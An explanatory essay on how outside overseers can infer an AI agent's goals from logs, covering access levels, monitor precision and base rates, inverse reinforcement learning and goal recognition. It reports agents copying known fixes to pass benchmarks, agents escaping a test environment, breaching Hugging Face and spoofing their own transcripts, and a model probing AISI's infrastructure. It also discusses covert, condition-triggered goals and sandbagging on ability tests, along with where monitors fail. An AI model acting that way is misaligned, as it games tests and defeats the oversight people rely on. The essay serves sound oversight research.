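# Auditing an AI agent's goals from its logged actions

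## What an outside overseer can see, and how its judgements are scored

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Auditing an agent's goals from its logged actions means inferring what it is aiming at from telemetry, the records of the commands it ran, the network traffic it sent and the files it changed. Regulators, business customers, incident investigators and the owners of websites that agents visit may all want to do this, and most of them work outside the company that built the agent. They rarely have access to the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the values it computes while running) and the private reasoning text it writes before acting. The hardest case for them is a covert goal, which the agent pursues while hiding it from its overseers.

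A routine bug fix gives an idea of what an outside overseer has to work with. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of real software bugs that the projects concerned have since fixed. One of its tasks concerns Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, and the way it converts configuration values to the right type. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, reproduce part of an agent's attempt at it from their work at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. At step 18 the agent wrote that it would look through the git history, the project's record of past changes, for a reference implementation. It then ran this command:

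`cd /app && git log --oneline --all --grep="ensure_type" | head -20`

The command succeeded. At step 19 the agent opened a summary of one change from the resulting list, and at step 20 it printed the full change, which was the fix Ansible's own developers had written after the bug report. The agent had found the solution to its task because the benchmark's copy of the project still contained that fix.

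| Part of the record at step 18 | Would an outside overseer hold it? |
|---|---|
| The command and its exit code | Yes, if the operator shares its tool-call log |
| The list of past changes that came back | Only if the operator stores outputs as well as commands |
| The agent's visible message about a reference implementation | In a full transcript, yes; in the host machine's own process log, no |
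| The agent's private thoughts, folded away in the published excerpt | Seldom |
| The model's activations | No, and the developer may not have saved them either |
| Network traffic | None exists, because the search ran on local files |

### Departure, concealment and purpose

Someone reading step 18 of the log might ask whether the agent departed from its declared task (the job its user openly gave it), whether the departure was deliberate and hidden, and what purpose the departure served. Readers can easily confuse these questions, which need different amounts of evidence.

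An overseer needs both the task and the actions to establish a departure, and the wording of the task can matter as much as the log. The judgement can be close, because programmers routinely read git history. In another Poolside run, on a computer-graphics task, the agent found a small published program that resembled the solution but was not a copy of it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this outright cheating, since relating a new problem to solved ones is an ordinary engineering skill. They then added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompts forbidding the agent to copy solutions from the web or from other parts of the git history. Copying became less common but did not disappear, and any agent that still did it was plainly breaking an instruction.

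An automated auditor can check runs at scale when it has the task and a full record of each run. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an automated auditor read 731 runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max at the coding company Cursor. The auditor judged that the agent had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the git history in 9%.

To identify deliberate concealment, an overseer needs to know what instructions the agent had received and what it told its user afterwards, as well as which commands it ran. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as separate things for monitoring to detect, but a single command can be consistent with all three. The Ansible agent wrote down what it was looking for, so its search was deliberate and hardly hidden.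 If its closing report had described the fix as its own work, the discrepancy between that report and step 20 would have been evidence of concealment, even though the command would have been the same.

Purpose is harder again. Jain describes a run on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug using the copy of jq on its machine, which happened to date from after the fix, so nothing went wrong. It inferred that the issue was already solved and went looking for the solution. An overseer with only the commands sees a failed reproduction followed by a search. That fits an agent that will take any route to a passing score. It also fits an agent that treats reusing an existing fix as good practice, or one that wants to check whether the bug report is out of date. These agents would behave differently in other situations, for instance if no test awaited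 them, and the log of one run contains no other situations. (Even a complete record of behaviour can leave the goal open, as the proofs in the next section show.)

### Levels of access

How far an overseer gets with these questions depends on what it may look at. Four levels matter:

- **Telemetry only.** The overseer has tool calls, network records and file changes, or some part of them.
- **Telemetry plus reasoning text.** It can also read what the model wrote to itself before acting.
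- **Permission to query the model.** It can run the model on inputs of its own choosing, and so create the other situations that a log lacks.
- **Weights and training data.** It can examine the model's computation and what the developer trained it on.

Writers on auditing usually describe access as black-, grey- or white-box, but they disagree about what grey-box means. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a grey-box investigator the logs, prompts and tool-call traces but no access to internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for partial access to internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data and source code. A claim that grey-box access is enough for an audit therefore means little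 unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the hypothetical example of a financial assistant that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it can correlate logs and prompts and replay the components it controls. The model's developer can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause, with less confidence. Even the developer's view is incomplete. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in a developer's tests.

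Reasoning text is the most valuable addition to telemetry for judging intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued for searching it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but conceded that some misbehaviour would go undetected. *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors reading the reasoning outperform monitors reading only actions in practical settings. This advantage may not last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor reasoning. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, concluded from 25 expert interviews that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode without intervention. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI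 Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on had weakened in AISI's pre-deployment tests, some faster than they had expected.

*Expanding External Access* notes that auditors who query a system can test only a small fraction of its possible inputs. Querying has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

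The evidence on whether auditors need access to a model's internals is mixed but favours having it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team restricted to ordinary queries did not. They also trained small networks to distinguish lies from honest replies in four large language models. Initial access to the hidden layers helped most, and deeper access added little. On kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training, more access sometimes failed to help. The experiments varied model access, the number of queries and the size of the detector, but not logs, so they don't show how useful a good activity log would be compared with access to the weights. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation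 probes, which read a model's internals, as the first layer of monitoring, and an outside overseer has no substitute for them.

These levels don't always come in order. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators read roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but said they could not query the main model involved (Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Goyal and colleagues add that three people had six days and seven pre-agreed questions, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

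### Who controls the record

A record is less useful to an overseer if the observed party can alter it. A self-reported signal is data that the observed party sends about itself and can switch off or falsify. An independent sensor is a source that the observed party doesn't control, such as another company's server log.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe how both arise in ordinary use. The company that runs an agent can see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to keep them. The provider of a tool or website sees only the requests that reach its service. Either can keep a log, so a single action may leave two records, each held by a different party. In one of Jain's examples, an agent asked GitHub, the site that hosts the project, which files a known fix had changed. The command would appear in the operator's log and the request would reach GitHub's servers, so an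 overseer with both records could notice if one were missing. The Ansible search can't be checked this way because it never left the agent's machine.

Reasoning text is also self-reported, even when it looks candid. Henry relays a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the Hugging Face agents had researched ways to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale spoofing, and METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. In another case, AISI had misconfigured a cyber-security test so that no solution existed, and the model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. By contrast with the transcripts, the security alert that went off in AISI's own systems did not depend on anything the model wrote about itself.

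An outside overseer often has to observe the company as well as the agent. Even if an operator's log is independent of the agent, it may still be the operator's own account of itself. Goyal and colleagues simulated this problem with 1,500 small classifiers, whose "developer" sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the models' internals was decisive for detecting the swap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard way for providers to disclose evidence to outside investigators, who must rely on the providers' cooperation.

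### Scoring a monitor

Suppose an overseer builds a monitor, a person or program that reads records of runs and flags suspicious ones. Four quantities describe how well it does:

- The **detection rate** $d$ is the share of covert runs that it flags.
- The **false positive rate** $f$ is the share of innocent runs that it flags.
- The **base rate** $b$ is the share of all runs that are covert.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged runs that are covert.

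Precision follows from the other three by Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Most monitors give each run a suspicion score and flag runs that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more covert runs but also more innocent ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, called AUC or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen covert run scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

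Researchers like the AUC because it doesn't depend on a threshold or a base rate, but for an overseer this is also a flaw. If a monitor may flag at most 1% of innocent runs, only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot matters, and a good average over the rest doesn't help.

The proportion of flagged runs that are covert depends heavily on the base rate. In a million runs, if 1 in 10,000 is covert, a monitor that catches 90% of covert runs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones will flag about 90 covert runs and 10,000 innocent ones.

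| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the monitor's 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, or about 1 in 112. If a reviewer needs half an hour per flag, finding each covert run takes about 56 hours of reading. Even if the monitor caught all 100 covert runs, only about 1 flag in 101 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 innocent runs.

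Axelsson (1999) introduced this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the hypothetical example of a small computer site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson thought most people would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

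For the same reason, the absence of a flag is uninformative. In the table above, 99.999% of the unflagged runs are innocent, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99% on the same measure.

Nobody knows the base rate of covert goals. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and found no real conversation at the highest severity. There were about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That suggests serious cases are rare, but the count leaves out any cases the monitor missed. Ordinary shortcuts can be far more common. At the 57% rate Jain found for looking up fixes on the web, the same monitor that was right once in 112 flags would have about 99% of its flags correct, so precision measured in one setting is almost no guide to precision in another.

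The detection rate is hard to measure because doing so requires cases where someone already knows the answer. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples people had identified by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. For covert goals, researchers mostly have to stage the known cases, and an agent with a real covert goal may not resemble the staged ones.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 87% of innocent 200-step runs. But combining evidence can also help the overseer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to address the base-rate problem, instead of reacting to every signal. An overseer can also check each flag with a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same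 error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 81 covert runs and about 100 innocent ones, and precision would rise from under 1% to about 45%. Their errors are unlikely to be independent when both read the same log, though, because if one wrongly flags an innocent command, the other probably will too.

Coastguards, navies and air-defence crews have worked with numbers like these for decades. They judge intent from tracks (time-ordered series of positions), and captains and pilots sometimes deceive them. Drone-defence crews have faced the same problem more recently. Ships and aircraft broadcast their own positions, but their crews can switch off or falsify the broadcast, so observers use radar as an independent check. Hostile craft are rare among heavy innocent traffic. Observers sometimes find out whether they were right, because someone boards the ship or recovers the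 drone. The comparison is imperfect because a ship can turn only as fast as its hull allows, while an agent can switch to an unrelated activity between two commands.

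## Why behaviour alone does not fix a single goal

Even with a complete and accurate record of how an agent behaves in some environment, an overseer may be unable to tell what the agent's goal is, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Most of the mathematics on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the actions and tries to recover the reward function, which stands in for the goal.

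The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. Later rewards count for less because a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

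Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found a large set of them. One member of the set is always the reward that equals zero everywhere. An agent that gains nothing from any action can't do better or worse, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

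$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ holds them when it takes action $a$. The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The condition is met when switching to another action for one step never increases that total. $R=0$ satisfies it, and the other solutions usually fill a whole region because the condition is only a set of linear inequalities. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the rule for choosing it comes from the observer, not the data.

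### Two rewards, one behaviour

A toy coding agent makes the problem concrete. It starts in the state Bug, with a bug to fix. It can fix the bug and move to Done, where nothing more happens, or it can first open a folder of passwords and move to Folder. From Folder it can fix the bug or go back to Bug. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Step | Reward $R$ | Reward $R'$ |
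|---|---|---|
| Bug → Done | 1 | 1 |
| Bug → Folder | 0 | 1.8 |
| Folder → Done | 1 | −1 |
| Folder → Bug | 0 | −2 |

The agent does the same thing under $R$ and $R'$, even though $R$ looks like the goal of finishing the task and $R'$ looks alarming because its largest reward is for opening the password folder. Under $R$, fixing the bug at once earns 1, and going through the folder first earns $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Under $R'$, fixing it at once also earns 1, and going through the folder first earns $1.8 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0.9$. An agent that starts in Folder also fixes the bug under both, because going back first would earn 0.1 less.

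The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example $\Phi$ is 2 for Folder and 0 for the other states. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs, and what remains is a single term that depends only on the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

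Potential-based reward shaping changes the total reward of every path from the same start by the same amount, so the ranking of those paths stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from positive linear changes, it is the only kind of change certain to do so when nothing more is known about the environment.

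Those linear changes are multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant to every reward. Amin and Singh compare the first to counting in cents instead of dollars, and treat the second as background income that the agent gets whatever it does. They note that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states describe the same incentives. Adding a constant leaves the incentives unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long it keeps receiving rewards. If a run ends when the task does, an extra point per step gives the agent a reason to take longer.

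### Which ambiguities matter in a new setting

Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the logged environment are a problem for an overseer only if they lead to different behaviour in another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They show that two such rewards rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same. The reward for an outcome that never happens in that environment can therefore be any number.

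| Change to the reward | Same optimal behaviour in a different environment? |
|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Yes |
| Add a constant | Yes, if the rewards never stop early |
| Potential shaping | Yes, if the discount factor is the same |
| S′-redistribution | Not guaranteed |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal in the logged environment | Not guaranteed |

Suppose the toy agent's true reward is $R$ plus an extra entry of 5 for trying the password folder and finding it locked. The folder is never locked on the logged machine, so the extra entry has no effect there and no log from that machine could reveal it. On a machine where the folder is locked, an agent with reward $R$ fixes the bug, but the agent with the extra entry tries the folder forever, because 5 per step totals 50 at this discount factor and fixing the bug is worth 1.

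The condition on the discount factor matters too. If we lowered the toy agent's discount factor to $\gamma = 0.5$ and kept the numbers in the table, the detour would earn $1.8 - 0.5 = 1.3$ under $R'$ and the agent would open the folder. Under $R$, the detour would earn only 0.5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this sensitivity into a method. They study an agent with some randomness in its choices, which takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. That helps the observer, because the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another. Even so, for any function $v$ that assigns a long-run value to each state, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy $\pi$ together with those values:

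$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

$T$ gives the transition probabilities and $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $v$. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state.

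Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. The Ansible agent that searched git history could have valued the search in itself or only the passing score it led to. An auditor would most like to know which, but the agent's choices in one environment may not show it. Cao and colleagues prove, however, that an observer can recover the reward up to an added constant after seeing the same agent act under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough.

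### When the agent's competence is also unknown

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its goal into actions, whether perfectly or with a known amount of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the observer lacks this knowledge. They had humans in mind, but their argument applies to any agent of unknown rationality. They split the agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps a reward function to a policy. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

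Their first result is that any reward fits any policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. An observer who sees the toy agent open the password folder could conclude that it values the passwords, or that it wants only to fix the bug and plans badly.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Three explanations come out close to the minimum for any policy:

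- The agent has no preferences and follows $\pi$ automatically.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and takes the best immediate action.
- The agent gets a penalty of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the worst immediate action.

An overseer learns nothing from any of these, because each only restates the policy in another form. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the negated reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, and this second pair takes only a few more symbols to describe.

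The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The proofs therefore hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. The claim that a sensible explanation of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. It rests on the argument that a sensible explanation must include much detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

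It can still be possible to infer a goal. People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they hope that a small set of such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data. An auditor cannot rely on observing the agent in more environments to remove this kind of ambiguity, so a report on the agent's goal has to state what the auditor assumes about its ability. If an agent reviews some code and misses a security hole, the log alone doesn't show whether it lacked the skill to find the hole or wanted to leave it open.

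### What limited assumptions and chosen tests can recover

An overseer can base assumptions about an agent's ability on measurements. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first uses controlled tasks to estimate what an agent can do. It then computes the best behaviour open to an agent with those abilities and compares this with what the agent does. If an agent reliably finds security holes in tests but misses an equally easy one at work, the overseer has some evidence about its aims. This inference fails if the agent holds back in the ability tests, as an agent with something to hide might.

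The assumptions don't have to be exactly right, but some errors are much worse than others. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. They also cite work on observers who were mistaken about which options the agent had, a mistake that can be catastrophic. Someone reading an agent's log could easily make this mistake, because a log records the command that ran but rarely the permissions, tools and files that the agent knew about and didn't use.

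If the overseer can assume the agent is competent, choosing the environments it acts in reveals much more about its goal. Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which covers scaling, constants and the zero reward, from experimental ambiguity, which arises when two different incentives lead to the same behaviour in the environment tested. Tests can't remove the first kind, but it has little practical importance. A small number of tests can remove the second kind completely if the overseer can set the environment's transitions freely.

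*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a simple version of the procedure. From each state, the subject can stay put or move to a fixed reference state whose reward is set at zero. The experimenter adds a known bonus or penalty to the subject's unknown reward for each state and sees whether the subject stays. If it stays, the sum of the two is at least zero. The experimenter then adjusts the bonus or penalty and tries again, halving the range of possible rewards each time, for all the states at once. After ten tests, a reward known only to lie between −1 and 1 is known to within about 0.002. For an agent suspected of wanting a password folder, this means finding the smallest penalty that makes it leave the folder alone.

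Someone who only reads logs does not choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues show that there is then generally no guarantee of identifying the reward. For example, if the same task keeps coming up, the observer learns nothing after the first time. The observer can still limit the number of serious mistakes in predicting behaviour. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that predicts what a person would do, receives a correct demonstration after each serious mistake, and makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown quantities in the reward and $\epsilon$ is the size of error above which a mistake counts as serious.

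Most of the theorems also assume that the observer knows the full policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reached. A log records only the path the agent took. Amin and Singh treat this more realistic case. More rewards are then possible, because the agent could have done anything in the states it didn't visit.

This also assumes that the agent pursues the same reward in every test. If the agent can tell a test from real work, then being tested is the one part of the state that the experimenter can't easily vary. Ten tests could then determine precisely what the agent does when tested without establishing what it does in real work.

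### Predicting behaviour in settings nobody has observed

An overseer who can predict what an agent will do next may not need to know its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far past behaviour allows such prediction. They assume that the agent chooses as if it had a causal model of the world and maximised expected utility within that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the overseer observed it. The overseer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. Prediction can fail even under these favourable assumptions.

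Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observer has complete data on ordinary patients and wants to know what the AI will choose for patients on a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Two causal models fit the data on ordinary patients exactly:

| | Do well on treatment 0 | Do well on treatment 1 | AI's choice |
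|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 0 |

The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned. The data limit the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage for patients on the second drug to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. That range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

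Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule a decision out. It has a simple form if the agent has no further information about the case and its decision doesn't affect how often the condition arises. Let $q$ be the share of observed cases in which the condition already held, and let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the average utilities of the two decisions in those cases. The smallest advantage that decision 1 could have in the agent's view, once something forces the condition to hold everywhere, is

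$$q\,(u_1-u_0) - (1-q)$$

The second term covers the cases where the condition didn't hold, since the observer never saw how they would have turned out if it had. In the medical example, $q$ is 0.4, $u_1$ is 1 and $u_0$ is 0.5, which gives −0.4. The observer can rule out decision 0 only if the result is above zero. Since $u_1-u_0$ can't exceed 1, this requires the condition to have held in more than half of the observed cases, however lopsided the outcomes were. I think this is a demanding requirement for any overseer interested in unusual circumstances.

 

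How much an agent's past behaviour rules out depends on the information available about the new setting. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Data on the new patients help a little, and observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. Even then, behaviour cannot answer some questions about intent. Bellot and colleagues define an agent as intending to be fair if, by its own model, changing a person's group would leave that person's expected outcome the same. Any behaviour is consistent with that intention, so an observer can never establish from behaviour that the agent meant to be unfair. Nor can an observer establish that the agent came close to being fair. An observer can, however, use behaviour to bound how much harm the agent expects its decisions to cause.

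The paper then relaxes the assumptions one at a time. If the agent's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), the worst case in the medical example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent ignores small differences in utility, the observer needs a correspondingly larger gap to rule a decision out. Knowing the causal structure can help the observer narrow the range.

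The relaxation closest to a covert goal lets the agent pursue a private utility that differs from the one the observer measures. If the private outcome is good at least 90% of the time when the measured one is good, the worst case is −0.64. With no assumption about how the two are related, the worst case is −1, and past behaviour has no predictive value. An auditor who suspects a covert goal is unsure how the two are related.

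### An agent that waits for a rare condition

An agent might do its declared task until some rare condition holds and then do something else. Until then, its log is the same as an honest agent's. The log is equally probable whether the agent is honest or conditional in this way, so reading it doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. A preference for simple explanations favours the honest agent, since the other needs an extra clause in its description. But that preference is part of the overseer's prior, and no number of runs in which the condition doesn't hold will strengthen it.

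Logging more runs helps if the condition comes up by chance in ordinary work. If it holds in a fraction $q$ of runs, the probability that it holds at least once in $N$ runs is $1-(1-q)^N$. For a condition that holds in 1 run in 10,000, an overseer needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance that the log contains at least one such run. Someone must then notice that run among the false alarms. If the condition never arises during the logged period, as with a future date, no number of runs is enough.

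Bellot and colleagues' bound leads to the same pessimistic conclusion for an overseer who wants to predict what happens when a change in the environment causes the condition. With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, the worst case can't rise above −0.9998, which is barely better than knowing nothing. The overseer could avoid this limit by creating the condition deliberately, but would have to guess what it was and have permission to run the agent. Researchers have tried such interventions on language models.

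### Whether there is a fact to find

The results so far assume that the agent has a goal that the observer doesn't know. Some philosophers doubt that assumption. Daniel Dennett argued that people attribute beliefs and goals to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on inside their heads.

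Rajcic and Søgaard examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues that measures how goal-directed a system is toward an outcome by how well we can predict its decisions if we assume it is optimising for that outcome. In the standard example of a mouse in a maze, assuming the mouse wants the cheese predicts its moves well if it keeps heading for the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard think such a measure reflects the observer's model as much as the mouse. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, and wandering looks the same as searching. In that maze, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero, which Rajcic and Søgaard say is also the highest score any behaviour could get. In another example, two mice compete, and one moves away from the cheese. The other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor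 sense of smell. Modelling what each mouse thinks about the other quickly becomes too much to compute.

Their best objection, to my mind, concerns how finely to describe a goal.

A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Each description predicts the same run. Similarly, if a language model blocks administrator access to its own weights, an auditor could describe its goal as keeping that one account out, preventing any change to the weights, or following a security policy too literally. Looking inside the model arguably doesn't settle the matter, because a classifier that identifies goals from activations is trained on examples labelled by people, who had to choose how finely to describe the goals.

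They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples don't require so strong a conclusion. The observer chooses the descriptions, but once two are fixed, which one predicts the agent better is a matter of fact, and two auditors with the same log can check each other's answer.

If goals are real states of a system, an auditor can treat the log as evidence of the agent's hidden goal. It can report that the agent probably has a certain goal and hope that access to the model's internals would settle the question. On Dennett's view, the auditor can report that one goal predicts the agent's behaviour better than the declared task does, over a stated range of situations. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, it should also state which goals it compared and in how much detail it described them.

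The views differ on the agent that waits for a rare condition. Someone who thinks goals are real states can say that the agent has a covert goal all along, while someone who counts only the behaviour so far has no grounds for saying so until the condition holds. Dennett's approach can attribute the goal earlier if the behaviour to be predicted includes what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up, but an overseer with only a log has no record of those. In practice, both kinds of auditor would start by listing candidate goals and working out how probable each one makes the recorded actions.

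## How candidate goals are scored from a partial record of actions

Computer scientists call this calculation goal recognition. An observer has a list of candidate goals and part of a record of what an agent did, and wants a probability for each goal. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

$$P(G\mid O) \propto P(O\mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $O$ is the observed part of the record and $G$ is one goal on the list. The prior $P(G)$ is the probability the observer gave that goal before seeing any actions. The likelihood $P(O\mid G)$ is the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every goal, then scales the products so that they add up to 1.

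The likelihood is the hard part to estimate, because nobody has data on how often agents with a given goal run a given command. Most methods therefore assume that agents are roughly efficient, so a goal explains the actions well if they are part of an efficient way to reach it. An observer can't avoid making some such assumption about the agent's competence.

### Extra cost as evidence

Suppose an agent may be walking to A or to B, each 10 steps from where it started. After 4 steps it is 6 steps from A and 8 from B. A trip to A will take 10 steps in all, the minimum. A trip to B will take 12, which is 2 more than necessary. If the likelihood is $e^{-\text{extra cost}}$, it is 1 for A and about 0.135 for B. With equal priors, the probability of A is

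$$\frac{1}{1+0.135}\approx 0.88$$

The 4 steps already taken count towards both totals and cancel out, so only the distances to the goal from the start and from the current position matter. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) found that a simpler formula for movement across a map gives the same result as the leading general method in less than half the time, under all but one set of conditions.

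How confident the observer should be depends on how efficient the agent is. The usual likelihood is $e^{-\beta\times\text{extra cost}}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more efficient agent. The example used $\beta=1$. For the same four steps, the probability of A falls to 0.73 with $\beta=0.5$ and rises to 0.98 with $\beta=2$. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes a formula that adjusts the observer's confidence when the agent's behaviour looks inefficient, whether the agent is irrational or deliberately deceptive.

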